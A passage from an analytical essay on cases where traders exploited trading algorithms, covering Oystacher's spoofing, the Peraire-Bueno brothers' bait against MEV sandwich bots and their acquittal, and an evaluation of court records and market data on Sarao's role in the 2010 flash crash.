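Suppose bids for 200 contracts are waiting at 100.00. The trader adds bids for 400 more, and algorithms that treat an excess of bids as a sign of rising prices add bids for another 100. The trader then sends an order to sell 300 contracts at 100.00. A setting in the trading software cancels the trader's own bids at almost the same moment, so the order is filled by the remaining bids for 300. Without the fake bids, only 200 contracts would have sold at that price.

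In *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, Judge Amy St. Eve (2016) summarised the CFTC's complaint. It alleged that Oystacher placed fake orders that at least doubled the number of contracts on offer or bid for at their prices or better. These orders joined the queue behind existing ones, which made them less likely to trade, and he cancelled them within a second. According to the complaint, a software setting called "avoid orders that cross" removed them within five milliseconds of his entering an order in the opposite direction, often as an iceberg, so the other traders had no time to withdraw the orders he had attracted.

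The complaint listed at least 5,207 such fake orders in 1,316 episodes between December 2011 and January 2014. They covered copper, crude oil, natural gas, an index of expected stock-market volatility and the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

Oystacher traded by hand, so the CFTC had no program to examine for evidence of his intentions. It had to rely on circumstantial evidence, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *US court determines that circumstantial evidence can prove manual spoofing* (2016). The CFTC's witnesses at a hearing in spring 2016 included Richard May of Citadel Securities and Matthew Wasko, formerly of HTG Capital Partners, two firms in the same business as 3Red. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder presented findings of spoofing. The defence's expert, Daniel Fischel, objected that Bessembinder had been biased in choosing and combining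 the evidence. *Alleged spoofer escapes injunction* (2016), a legal blog post, reports that Bessembinder's reply satisfied the judge.

St. Eve nevertheless refused to ban Oystacher from trading before the trial, though she restricted how he could trade. In December 2016 the two sides agreed on a final order, which included a finding that he and his firm had run a manipulative and deceptive spoofing scheme and imposed a $2.5 million penalty (CFTC, *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC*, 2016). The order also put their futures trading under an independent monitor for three years, as another law firm, Constantine Cannon (2016), noted.

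The case provides weaker evidence about algorithms than Coscia's. The CFTC alleged that the fake orders had drawn in human traders as well as programs, and the case was settled without a full trial that might have distinguished the effects on each.

Order data alone can be a weak basis for proving intent. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* describes a 2023 complaint that the CFTC later dropped for good. The defence had argued that the firm's documents did not support the charge, that the regulator was relying mainly on an economist who had never traded commodity futures, and that the orders were typical of fast-moving energy markets.

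### Bait for the sandwich bots

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, faced charges over a scheme that combined a behavioural hack with a software flaw. Prosecutors accused them of taking about $25 million from automated traders in 12 seconds in April 2023. The trades took place on Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. Participants known as validators check transactions and add them to the ledger in batches called blocks. Traders can see many of one another's transactions before validators add them.

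The brothers targeted sandwich bots, programs that trade just before and just after somebody else's waiting order. Suppose a user has asked to buy a large amount of a token priced at $1.00. The bot buys first and pushes the price to $1.05. The user's purchase then goes through at the worse price and pushes it to $1.10, and the bot sells at a profit. The bot buys ahead of any waiting purchase large enough to make this profitable, so anyone who posts such a purchase can make the bot spend money.

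*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the brothers posted eight such transactions as bait. In one example from the trial, a bot responded by exchanging $2.3 million in USDC, a cryptocurrency meant to be worth one dollar, for $8.25 worth of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. Such a purchase makes sense only if the bot can immediately resell at the inflated price.

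The bait alone would have made the brothers ordinary victims of a sandwich trade, so they also had to stop the bots from completing the sequence. They did this by exploiting a flaw in software unrelated to the bots' trading rule. Most validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which lets specialist builders assemble the blocks. A service called a relay receives the builder's block and hands its contents to the validator after the validator signs a header, which summarises the block.

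The brothers ran their own validators, 16 of them according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. When one of these was due to add a block that contained the bots' trades, it signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay, Ultrasound, did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers could then see the bots' trades before they were final and substitute their own transactions.

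The $25 million is therefore a poor measure of what behavioural hacking can earn. The bait got the bots to commit their money, but the brothers could collect it only because of the relay's flaw. Even without the bait, the flaw would have been worth something, because it would have exposed any trades that other people's orders had already attracted.

The brothers' trial in New York ended in November 2025 without a verdict. DL News reported that it was the first criminal prosecution to centre on maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit traders can make from the order in which transactions enter the blockchain. The jurors had repeatedly asked for definitions of words such as "misleading" and "intentional". Some cried, and many told the judge they had not slept. Prosecutors wanted a second trial.

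On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men of all charges, so there will be no retrial. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it, and she found that the prosecution had not proved one. The zeros in the header were false, but the relay never read them, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The money-laundering charge depended on the fraud charge, so it failed too.

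### Can a trader deceive an algorithm?

Prosecutors had described the bots as victims, duped into trading when the brothers posed as an honest validator. According to Blockworks, a cryptocurrency publication, the defence answered that a validator is only code, and that code cannot pose as honest or dishonest. That argument would excuse too much, since Coscia also acted through programs. A jury convicted him because of what he had asked the programmer to build.

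His case also suggests that a message read only by machines can still deceive someone. Park understood the intended audience to be other algorithms, and the conviction for commodities fraud still stood. People own those algorithms, decide what they should respond to, and lose the money.

Clarke's ruling is consistent with this. She rejected the false header as a basis for fraud because it had not changed what the relay software did. Her test suggests that a false field might have counted if the software had read it and acted on it, and she did not need to hold that software cannot be misled. Behavioural hacking always meets that part of the test, since it works only when the input changes what the target does, so the dispute is then about whether the input was false.

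Larsen and Veiby had a good defence, because they bought and sold real shares. If Timber Hill's program reacted to ten shares as it did to a thousand, that was its owner's choice. A spoof order is harder to defend. In the Deutsche Bank traders' case, the Seventh Circuit held that an order signals an intention to trade, which a spoofer does not have. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The white collar appeal seventh circuit holds spoofing is fraud*, later defendants argued that spoofing misrepresents supply and demand but not the asset or its price, so anyone who trades with a spoofer receives exactly what they paid for. The court rejected that argument too.

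The brothers' bait resembles a spoof order. They posted it to provoke a reaction, and the scheme depended on the sequence not finishing as the bots' programmers expected. For Clarke, the market was part of the difference. She found that the transactions contained no misrepresentations and "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting ..." (*US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post). She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" (quoted in Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). Traders on a futures exchange can expect orders to be sincere because the law forbids insincere ones, but no comparable rule protected sandwich bots, which make their money at other users' expense.

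She drew a comparison with Avraham Eisenberg, who manipulated the price of a token called MNGO in 2022 and made millions from a design flaw in Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency trading platform. A judge overturned Eisenberg's fraud conviction in 2025. The parallel is not exact, because the judge had two grounds for that decision. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) reports that prosecutors had failed to prove a material misrepresentation and had also brought the case in the wrong district.

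Assistant prosecutor Danielle Kudla told the brothers' jury that nobody may lie to people for personal gain, whether by phone, online or on Ethereum. That principle is sound, but it does not settle who, if anyone, had promised what. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, worried that the "honest validator" theory would let the government write its own code of conduct for Ethereum. Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or had broken a law they were not charged under.

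A lack of rules cannot explain the Norwegian acquittal, because the Oslo exchange had rules against manipulation and the majority agreed that the trades matched their wording. Together, the cases support the narrower principle that triggering a machine's known reaction is not deceptive in itself, but can be fraud if the trigger implies something untrue that traders in that market are entitled to believe. Even this principle is a generalisation from two legal systems and several different offences. The split among the Norwegian judges and the New York jury's failure to agree suggest that a similar case could easily be decided differently.

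### What trial records can establish

Courts can establish what a trader knew and intended, which is almost never clear from market data. Larsen explained how he had learned the program's behaviour, and Coscia described the pattern he had seen on his screen. The cancellation rules in Coscia's software were written evidence of a plan. Trials can also identify who lost money, such as Timber Hill and the three firms that testified against Coscia.

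It is harder to show that a particular order caused a particular program to trade. The Norwegian case comes closest, because the program's rule was so simple that each purchase had a known effect. In the other cases, the courts had to infer the program's reaction from timing, patterns in the orders and testimony by firms with an interest in the result.

A trader can be convicted of spoofing even if everyone ignored the fake orders, and under the CFTC's guidance a single order is enough. Proof of spoofing in a case such as Navinder Sarao's prosecution over the flash crash therefore does not prove that any algorithm responded.

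A handful of cases also cannot show how common the technique is. Authorities hear about a scheme when an exchange notices odd orders or a firm complains, and they tend to charge the people against whom they have good evidence. The schemes that reach court are therefore more likely to be ones that ran for a long time or left incriminating software behind. Exploiting a program with real purchases and sales leaves records that look much like ordinary trading. Two people found Timber Hill's weakness independently within a few months, so others may well have found it too, but anyone who used it unnoticed would not appear in a court file.

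## The flash crash: what the case records show

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began in E-mini futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and spread to shares within minutes. Scharre treated it as a case of behavioural hacking, which implies that Navinder Sarao placed deceptive orders that day, that other firms' algorithms reacted to them, and that this reaction caused the crash. The court documents provide strong evidence of the deceptive orders but much weaker evidence of the reaction and its effect. Times below are New York time, an hour ahead of the Chicago time in those documents.

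### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

The market was nervous before anything unusual happened. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) blamed this largely on worsening economic news from Europe in *Crash Cart*, and added that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. The FBI agent Gregory LaBerta (2015) noted in *Criminal Complaint*, his sworn statement against Sarao, that the Dow Jones index was already down more than 300 points by early afternoon.

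Trading was still very heavy. Terrence Duffy (2010) of the CME told the US Senate that 5.7 million E-mini contracts changed hands that day, about 1.6 million of them between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m. That hour's volume was nearly as high as a normal day's. The CFTC's civil complaint against Sarao, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), gives an average daily volume of about 1.7 million over the period it covers.

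At 2:32 a mutual fund company's execution algorithm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion, to hedge against a falling market. The regulators' reports do not name the company, but Reuters obtained a CME document that identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to a story carried by NBC 5.

The steep fall began at about 2:41. By 2:44 the E-mini had lost 3%, and at 2:45 it lost another 1.7% in 15 seconds. Shares followed it down, and the Dow dropped a further 600 points between 2:42 and 2:47. Some shares fell much more than the main indices.

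At 2:45:28, just after the E-mini had reached its lowest price of the day, the CME's systems halted trading in it for five seconds. This safeguard, called stop logic, is meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and trigger another. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011).

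Prices rose after the restart, and by 3:00 p.m. most shares had recovered. The gap between bids and offers soon returned to normal, but the order book still held far fewer orders than before the fall, according to CFTC findings reported by FIA, a futures industry association.

### The official explanation

The CFTC investigated the crash with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. Their staff published preliminary findings on 18 May 2010 and a final report on 30 September, both available under the heading *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

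The final report traced the crash to Waddell & Reed's sale and the rule that set its pace. The algorithm was programmed to sell about 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it finished. For example, it would sell about 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 had changed hands, and about 3,600 after a minute in which 40,000 had. The rule makes sense when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

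On 6 May trading was heavy even though few people wanted to keep the contracts the fund was selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes what happened. High-frequency traders were among the first buyers of the fund's contracts and built up a net holding of about 3,300. They seldom hold more than three or four thousand, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the total, mostly by passing them back and forth among themselves. All of this counted as volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them, which spread the fall to the stock market.

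This account describes the kind of unforeseen interaction between automated systems that Scharre listed separately from deliberate attacks, and it involves no deception. The fund's algorithm still had a weakness much like Timber Hill's, since anyone who could inflate trading volume could make it sell faster. According to the regulators, the high-frequency traders inflated volume just by trading with one another.

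Eric Hunsader, whose firm Nanex distributes market data, disputed that the fund was to blame, calling its algorithm a red herring in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Paul Zubulake, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, concluded from the report that "there was no market manipulation" (quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

The report cannot support that conclusion, because the investigators had not looked for spoofing. James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, oversaw the agency's work on the report. He later told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by Treasury & Risk, that his team had the CME's entire order book but had not considered spoofing. The team was not used to such data and called the exchange every day for help interpreting it. Congress did not ban spoofing by name until two months after the crash, and the ban took effect in July 2011.

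The CME, however, had already noticed Sarao. In March 2010 it told his broker that his orders had generated 1,613 error messages in five minutes. LaBerta believed other traders had received these messages when they tried to trade with orders Sarao had cancelled. Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what "the high frequency geeks" did all day. The exchange reminded him in a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, that orders entered before the market opened had to be made in good faith.

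### How Sarao's program worked

Sarao was his firm's only employee and traded from his parents' house in west London. From January 2009 he asked several programmers to add functions to his trading software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) quotes his emails to them. In one he discussed making a program workable "in terms of me moving the market". In another he asked for order sizes that were easy to vary, because people would recognise repeated ones and make "my spoofing pointless". He also wanted a "cancel if close" function, which would withdraw an order when the market price came near it.

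The finished program placed four to six large sell orders at neighbouring prices, usually starting three or four ticks above the best offer. An E-mini tick is 0.25 index points, worth $12.50 a contract. Sarao first switched the program on at 10:20 that morning, when the best offer was 1,163.25. The program offered 500 contracts at 1,164.00, 600 at 1,164.25, 500 at 1,164.50 and 500 at 1,164.75.

Whenever the best offer moved, the program moved all the orders by the same amount, typically within half a second. If the best offer fell to 1,163.00, for example, the lowest fake order fell to 1,163.75. Buyers could reach that order only by taking everything on offer at three lower prices before the program could respond. Other traders could still see the fake orders, because the exchange displayed the ten best prices on each side.

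The program was meant to keep its orders from trading, and it seldom failed. Sarao later settled the CFTC's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), a court order whose terms both sides accept, records that he switched the program on 3,653 times and placed 19,888 orders with it, of which only 90 traded even in part.

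Sarao made his money with separate, genuine orders. While the program was on, he repeatedly sold contracts and bought them back slightly cheaper. After switching it off, he bought contracts and resold them as the price recovered. Coscia's decoys worked within a fraction of a second, whereas Sarao's program usually stayed on for about seven minutes. During that time the E-mini fell by just over one tick on average, and his genuine trades earned at least 1.7 times as much per contract as they did when he had no fake orders in the book.

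Those averages are some of the best evidence in the case that other traders responded, but Sarao chose when to switch the program on and may have picked moments when the price was likely to fall anyway. An academic expert who advised the investigators found that prices typically rebounded when Sarao switched it off. Good timing is a less natural explanation for the rebounds, although he chose those moments too.

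The investigators also found that, on sample days in April and May 2010, sell orders exceeded buy orders by about 500 contracts when Sarao's program was off and by about 3,000 when it was on. The difference of 2,500 contracts is roughly the size of Sarao's own orders at the time, so it does not show that anyone else changed their behaviour.

### Sarao's orders on 6 May

| New York time | Sarao's orders | E-mini market |
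|---|---|---|
| 10:20 a.m. | Program on for nearly seven minutes, offering 2,100 contracts | Price falls 0.39% |
| 12:17 p.m. | Program on again, offering 3,000 contracts | Price falls 3.61% by 2:40 |
| 1:33 p.m. | Sarao starts adding large sell orders by hand | |
| 2:13 p.m. | A sixth program order raises the total to 3,600 contracts | |
| 2:32 p.m. | Program still on | Waddell & Reed starts selling |
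| 2:40:12 p.m. | Program off, all its orders cancelled | |
| 2:41 to 2:45 p.m. | Period of manual orders ends at 2:45 | Price falls 3%, then another 1.7% |

The session that began at 12:17 was exceptionally long, lasting nearly two and a half hours. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million, and made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the order book. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. Over the whole day it ran for nearly four and a half hours and made more than 81,000 changes. Sarao's changes involved more than 20 million contracts, compared with fewer than 19 million for all other traders combined.

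Very few, if any, of the program's orders traded. LaBerta's statement gives the total as zero, and the consent order gives it as 81 contracts. Sarao also entered 135 sell orders by hand between 1:33 and 2:45, each for 188 or 289 contracts, and cancelled 132 of them before any part traded. The consent order does not break down these manual orders by minute, so it does not show how much spoofing he did after 2:40.

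Sarao made $879,018 from the E-mini on 6 May, close to the $876,823 he had made two days earlier, when there was no crash. He preferred volatile markets, and wrote in 2012 that he had earned most of his wealth on no more than 20 days. But his profit on 6 May was not unusual for him, and it does not suggest that he gained anything extra from the collapse.

The simplest version of the case against him does not explain why the steepest fall in price began about a minute after he switched the program off. If his fake orders were holding the price down, cancelling them should have let it rise, as it usually did.

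A rough calculation suggests that cancelling Sarao's orders brought so little relief because most of the imbalance came from other people's orders. At 2:40 his 3,600 contracts almost equalled the entire buy side of the book. If they were also a quarter of the sell side, traders were offering 14,400 contracts and bidding for about 3,600, an imbalance of −0.6. Without his orders the imbalance would still have been −0.5, with three contracts on offer for each one bid for.

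A defender of the charge could reply that Sarao's orders still affected the market after he cancelled them. Two hours of apparent selling might have led other traders to withdraw bids or add sell orders, and they would not necessarily have reversed those decisions as soon as he cancelled. This is plausible, but the case then depends on how other traders had reacted earlier in the afternoon. On that point, the consent order states only in general terms that many participants use automated systems to analyse imbalances. It identifies no firm whose program reacted to Sarao's orders on 6 May.

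### From arrest to sentence

LaBerta signed his statement in February 2015, and British police arrested Sarao at home on 21 April. In September a US grand jury indicted him on 22 counts: one of wire fraud, ten of commodities fraud, ten of price manipulation and one of spoofing. He fought extradition for about a year through several appeals, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016) recounts.

On 9 November 2016, after his extradition, Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. He was the second person convicted of criminal spoofing in US futures markets, after Coscia. The Reuters report was headlined *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (Fortune, 2016), which could suggest that he pleaded guilty to causing the crash.

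Neither charge required prosecutors to prove that. The spoofing count concerned orders he placed on 10 March 2014, and it could not have covered the crash because the ban was not yet in force in 2010. The wire fraud count covered his whole scheme from 2009 to 2014. Two other counts, one of commodities fraud and one of price manipulation, dealt specifically with 6 May 2010. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), prosecutors agreed to drop both after sentencing, along with the other remaining counts.

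The consent order followed within days. It required Sarao to give up $12.9 million in gains and pay a penalty of twice that amount, more than $38 million in total, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). It also banned him permanently from trading futures. Authorities estimated that he had made about $40 million in all from the E-mini, so they attributed less than a third of his profits to the spoofing techniques they had measured.

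Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced Navinder Sarao on 28 January 2020 to a year of home detention. The anticipated guideline range in his plea agreement was 78 to 97 months in prison, before any reduction for cooperation. But prosecutors asked her not to send him back to prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*. He had already spent four months in a London jail, had a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome and had helped prosecutors build cases against other traders.

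### What the guilty plea settles

Sarao almost certainly placed deceptive orders on 6 May, the day of the crash. He admitted placing thousands of orders to make other people react, without intending to trade them. He also admitted switching on the layering program about 14 times that day and placing about 85 orders with it. His emails from 2009 describe the same plan, which supports his admissions even though defendants sometimes plead guilty to get a better deal.

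Sarao also agreed that his fake orders had led others to trade in thousands of instances. By accepting the facts alleged in the wire fraud count and the CFTC's complaint, he conceded that he had added to an imbalance that regulators considered one cause of the crash. These admissions deserve less weight than those about his own intentions, because he could not see inside other firms' programs and had no special knowledge of why the market collapsed. He promised not to dispute the consent order's findings in public, so any later silence about them is not further evidence against him.

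Judge Andrea Wood found that Sarao had created artificial prices several times on 6 May and had contributed to "an extreme order book imbalance". She cited the regulators' view that an imbalance had helped to drain the market of buyers, and that this had contributed to the crash. She did not find that his trading was necessary for the crash.

The regulators' view that she cited came from their preliminary findings of May 2010, not from the final report that emphasised Waddell & Reed's sale. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes one tentative passage from those findings, in which the regulators wrote that selling pressure "may have contributed to declining prices".

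The CFTC was inconsistent about which price fall it linked to Sarao's orders. In the body of its complaint, it argued that the imbalance had contributed to the conditions behind the 3.61% fall between 12:17 and 2:40, before the crash began. In a press release announcing the charges, the CFTC (2015) said the same imbalance had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash itself.

No court tested either version at trial. The government's expert never had to defend the price estimates before a jury, and no trading firm told a jury that its program had lost money to Sarao, as three firms did at Coscia's trial. The punishment did not depend on which version was right, because the plea agreement based its guideline range on Sarao's $12.9 million gain, not on other people's losses, and the CFTC set its penalty at a multiple of the same figure. Once Sarao had decided to settle, neither side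 had much reason to argue about what caused the crash.

According to the case files, Sarao used the layering program on at least 442 trading days, and a flash crash occurred on only one of them, so his orders alone were not enough to cause one. They could still have contributed on 6 May, when he kept them in place for much longer than usual in a market already short of buyers. Economists have since tried to estimate their effect that day from market data.

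## The flash crash: what the market data show

Market data can help show whether trading algorithms reacted to Navinder Sarao's fake orders on 6 May 2010, and whether their reaction caused the crash. The reaction could have been real but much too small to cause a crash, so most of the argument is about its size. Price moves are usually measured in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent. With the E-mini near 1,165, one tick was worth about two basis points. The contract lost about 500 basis points in the minutes before the trading halt.

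### Hendershott's estimates

The CFTC's claims about prices relied on an analysis by Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston, set out the main figures from that analysis and criticised them in a 2015 blog post, *A Matter of Magnitudes*.

Hendershott compared the number of contracts offered for sale at the ten best prices with the number bid for, and recorded how the price moved over the next five seconds. At the most lopsided moments, sell orders exceeded buy orders by more than 3,000 contracts, or buy orders exceeded sell orders by more than 5,000. The price then moved by an average of about 0.06 basis points, or one thirty-fifth of a tick.

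That method misses knock-on effects. A new sell order can lower the price, which can prompt more selling, which can lower the price again. To capture these effects, Hendershott used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each quantity depends on the recent values of all the others. Traders number the prices in an order book outwards from the best one, so an offer three ticks above the best offer is usually at level 4. In Hendershott's model, a new order to sell 1,000 contracts at levels 4 to 7, where Sarao placed most of his orders, lowers the price by about 0.3 basis points, or a seventh of a tick. Sarao had 3,600 contracts on offer shortly before the crash. If the effect grows in proportion to the number of contracts, they lowered the price by about half a tick.

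Hendershott also reported that the price fell by a statistically significant amount after Sarao switched his program on, and rose after he switched it off. Pirrong noticed that Hendershott did not give the size of either move. The consent order later gave the average fall as just over one tick, for sessions that typically lasted seven minutes.

Hendershott was cautious about the crash itself. He wrote that the program "contributed to the overall Order Book imbalances and market conditions" that regulators blamed for the shortage of buyers, but he left it to the regulators to connect the imbalance with the crash. The lawyer Steven Lofchie, who quotes this passage in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, objects that everyone who places an order contributes to one side of the book or the other.

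### What the critics made of them

Pirrong's main objection was that the estimates were thousands of times smaller than the crash. He also suspected that investigators had chosen their days to suit the case. The CFTC's complaint lists 12 days on which Sarao allegedly moved the price, out of at least 800 on which he traded. The 12 include 6 May 2010 and the two days before it, and a random selection would almost never include all three. If investigators picked days when the price moves suited their case, even these small estimates are probably too high.

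A more damaging criticism is that Hendershott did not measure the effect of Sarao's orders separately. His model estimates the effect of anybody's orders at levels 4 to 7 and assumes that Sarao's had the same effect. Investigators knew which orders were Sarao's, so Hendershott could have tested this assumption by giving them their own variable. Their effect could have been smaller or larger than that of other traders' orders. On the 12 days, Sarao cancelled more than 99% of the program's orders before any part traded, whereas other traders did so with fewer than half of their orders of similar size. Some firms may have programmed their algorithms to ignore large orders that always stayed too far from the market price to trade. Others may have treated an order that followed the price down as a sign of a determined seller.

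Pirrong also argued that Sarao could not have pushed prices steadily downwards, because each rebound undid the fall before it. This argument is reasonable for a day such as 4 May, when Sarao switched the program on 31 times, but less convincing for the afternoon of 6 May, when he left it on for nearly two and a half hours.

Paul Peterson of the University of Illinois examined Sarao's profits in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (2015). On the eight days that prosecutors had described in full, Sarao usually made less than one tick ($12.50) per contract. On 4 May 2010, he made $876,823 from buying and selling 130,030 contracts, or $6.74 each. Peterson found it hard to imagine that someone who moved the price so little had triggered a fall of nearly 600 points in the Dow.

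However, a trader's profit is a poor measure of damage, because it depends on how much of a price move the trader captures, and others can lose far more. In Byrd's simulated market, the learning program gained less than 1% of what the imbalance traders lost.

Law professors Ronald Filler and Jerry Markham expected evidence like Hendershott's to be hard to defend at trial. In *The Flash Crash Case Against Sarao* (2015), they explain that opposing experts can nearly always name some influence on prices that a statistical model leaves out. By their count, the CFTC had won only one contested manipulation case in its forty-year history.

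### The order book in milliseconds

The most detailed test of the claim that Sarao's spoofing materially contributed to the crash is *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, an economist, a law professor and an astrophysicist. They questioned that claim but did not doubt that he had spoofed. Eric Aldrich called the spoofing allegations "100 percent correct" in UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'*.

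The data are the CME's record of the ten best bids and offers, timed to the millisecond. On 6 May the order book looked ordinary until the afternoon, when sell orders began to outnumber buy orders by an unusual margin. In the half-hour before the crash, the imbalance was far above its typical level for the previous month.

Bids and offers were fairly balanced at levels 1 to 4 of the order book, but sell orders dominated from level 5 outwards. Sarao's program explains part of this pattern. Some of the sell orders furthest from the best price may also have been old orders left behind as prices fell. Similar imbalances appeared on several days in late April and early May, when Sarao was also using his program, but the market did not crash on those days.

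To find out whether deep imbalances predict price falls, Aldrich and colleagues took 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, two from each month. They chose the days at random, except that they made sure to include 6 May 2010 and the CME's busiest day for order messages. They then fitted the equation

r(t) = β₀ + β₁d(t − 1) + ε(t)

where r is the price change over five seconds, d is the number of contracts on offer minus the number bid for in the previous five seconds, and ε is whatever the imbalance fails to predict. The table gives β₁ for 2,400 extra sell contracts, the amount Sarao showed when he placed 600 at each of four levels. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

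| Price levels | Change over five seconds, all 34 days (basis points) | Without 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0647* | +0.0698* |
| 2 to 3 | +0.0072 | +0.0087 |
| 4 to 7 | −0.0135* | −0.0084 |
| 8 to 10 | −0.0099 | −0.0062 |
| All ten | −0.0026 | +0.0003 |

Extra sell orders at the best price are associated with a later price rise, the opposite of what a spoofer wants. Aldrich and colleagues attribute this to how the best prices constantly disappear and return. When the short queue at the best offer vanishes, the longer queue behind it becomes the new best offer, and the order book briefly looks weighted towards sell orders.

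At Sarao's usual levels, the effect is in the direction he would have hoped for, but it is a fall of only 0.0135 basis points, or about a 160th of a tick. The crash was some 37,000 times larger.

That ratio exaggerates the gap, because it compares an effect over five seconds with a fall that took several minutes. If the effect repeated every five seconds while the orders stayed in the book, 2,400 fake contracts would lower the price by about 0.7 basis points over the four and a half minutes of the crash, roughly 1/700 of the actual fall.

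The same calculation gives the CFTC's case more support when applied to the long session from 12:17 to 2:40. Sarao's 3,000 contracts, later 3,600, would have lowered the price by about 30 basis points, or about 100 using Hendershott's figure for the most lopsided moments. The E-mini actually fell by 361 basis points. Both estimates are on the high side, because they assume that the effect never wore off and that the imbalance caused every fall it preceded. They still allow for the fake orders to have contributed noticeably to the slow afternoon decline, which the body of the CFTC's complaint linked to them, but for almost no direct contribution to the crash.

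The estimate for levels 4 to 7 is statistically significant only when the sample includes 6 May. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that Sarao happened to run his program heavily on a day when prices collapsed for other reasons.

Their own vector autoregression, which follows the effects of a sudden 2,400-contract addition for just over two minutes, gives a less clear-cut result. Excluding 6 May shrinks the cumulative effect at levels 4 to 7 by about two-fifths, but it remains statistically significant. The effect does not exceed two hundredths of a basis point at any level. Deep sell orders therefore seem to have had a slight influence on ordinary days as well, which is evidence that somebody was reacting to them.

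### A crash without a spoofer

Aldrich and colleagues also built a simulated market to see whether it could crash with no spoofer present. One agent stands for ordinary participants, who buy, sell and post orders at random. Two others stand for high-frequency traders. If the price has dropped by at least two ticks over two turns, a high-frequency trader sells to everybody bidding at the best price and posts new quotes below it. The next high-frequency trader may then do the same, and the price slides. (The rule also works in reverse, when the price rises.)

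Each run covers about 17 minutes of market time and counts as a crash if the price moves by more than 5% within roughly a minute. In one version, the modellers imitated Waddell & Reed's sale by raising the share of ordinary participants' actions that were sales or sell orders from 50% to 54%.

| Turns taken by ordinary participants | Runs that crashed | Runs that crashed with extra selling |
|---|---|---|
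| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 20% | 72% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

The simulated market is much more fragile than a real one. With turns split evenly, more than half of these 17-minute runs crash even without extra selling. But the model makes the regulators' explanation more precise by showing that a modest excess of selling becomes more dangerous as ordinary participants leave.

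But the model can't show that Sarao played no part in the crash. None of its agents responds to order-book imbalance, so a fake order deep in the book could not have affected them. The modellers also set the number of ordinary participants in advance, whereas anyone who blames Sarao would argue that his orders helped to drive those participants away.

### Could an average hide a trigger?

A regression of this kind measures an average effect. Thirty-four trading days contain roughly 160,000 five-second intervals, and the crash occupied about 54 of them. If some firms had programmed their algorithms to keep bidding until the imbalance towards sell orders passed a limit, an order that pushed it past the limit would have an enormous effect, but orders on other days would have hardly any. The average effect would be tiny, and its statistical significance could easily depend on whether the sample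 included the day of the crash. Aldrich and colleagues' results for levels 4 to 7 show this pattern, so they are as consistent with a hidden limit as with a coincidence.

The firms' rules are secret, so outsiders can't check whether any had such a limit. Aldrich and colleagues conceded that algorithms may have been searching for imbalances deep in the order book. They wrote that if those imbalances contributed to slower traders leaving, nobody could disprove the mechanism afterwards. Pirrong also accepted the possibility in theory but thought it could never be proved, comparing the task to identifying which butterfly in the Amazon had caused a particular storm.

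This is a serious objection to ruling Sarao out, but it does little to support the charge against him. In a market close to such a limit, any large trader could have triggered the collapse. Waddell & Reed was selling real contracts, and each sale used up a bid, which a fake order does not do. Sarao's orders had been in the book for more than two hours without triggering a collapse, and he had used the same method on many calmer days.

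Waddell & Reed's role is disputed. According to Filler and Markham, the CME objected to the regulators' account because the fund's orders were a small part of the trading and other traders paid them little attention.

### How the fast traders behaved

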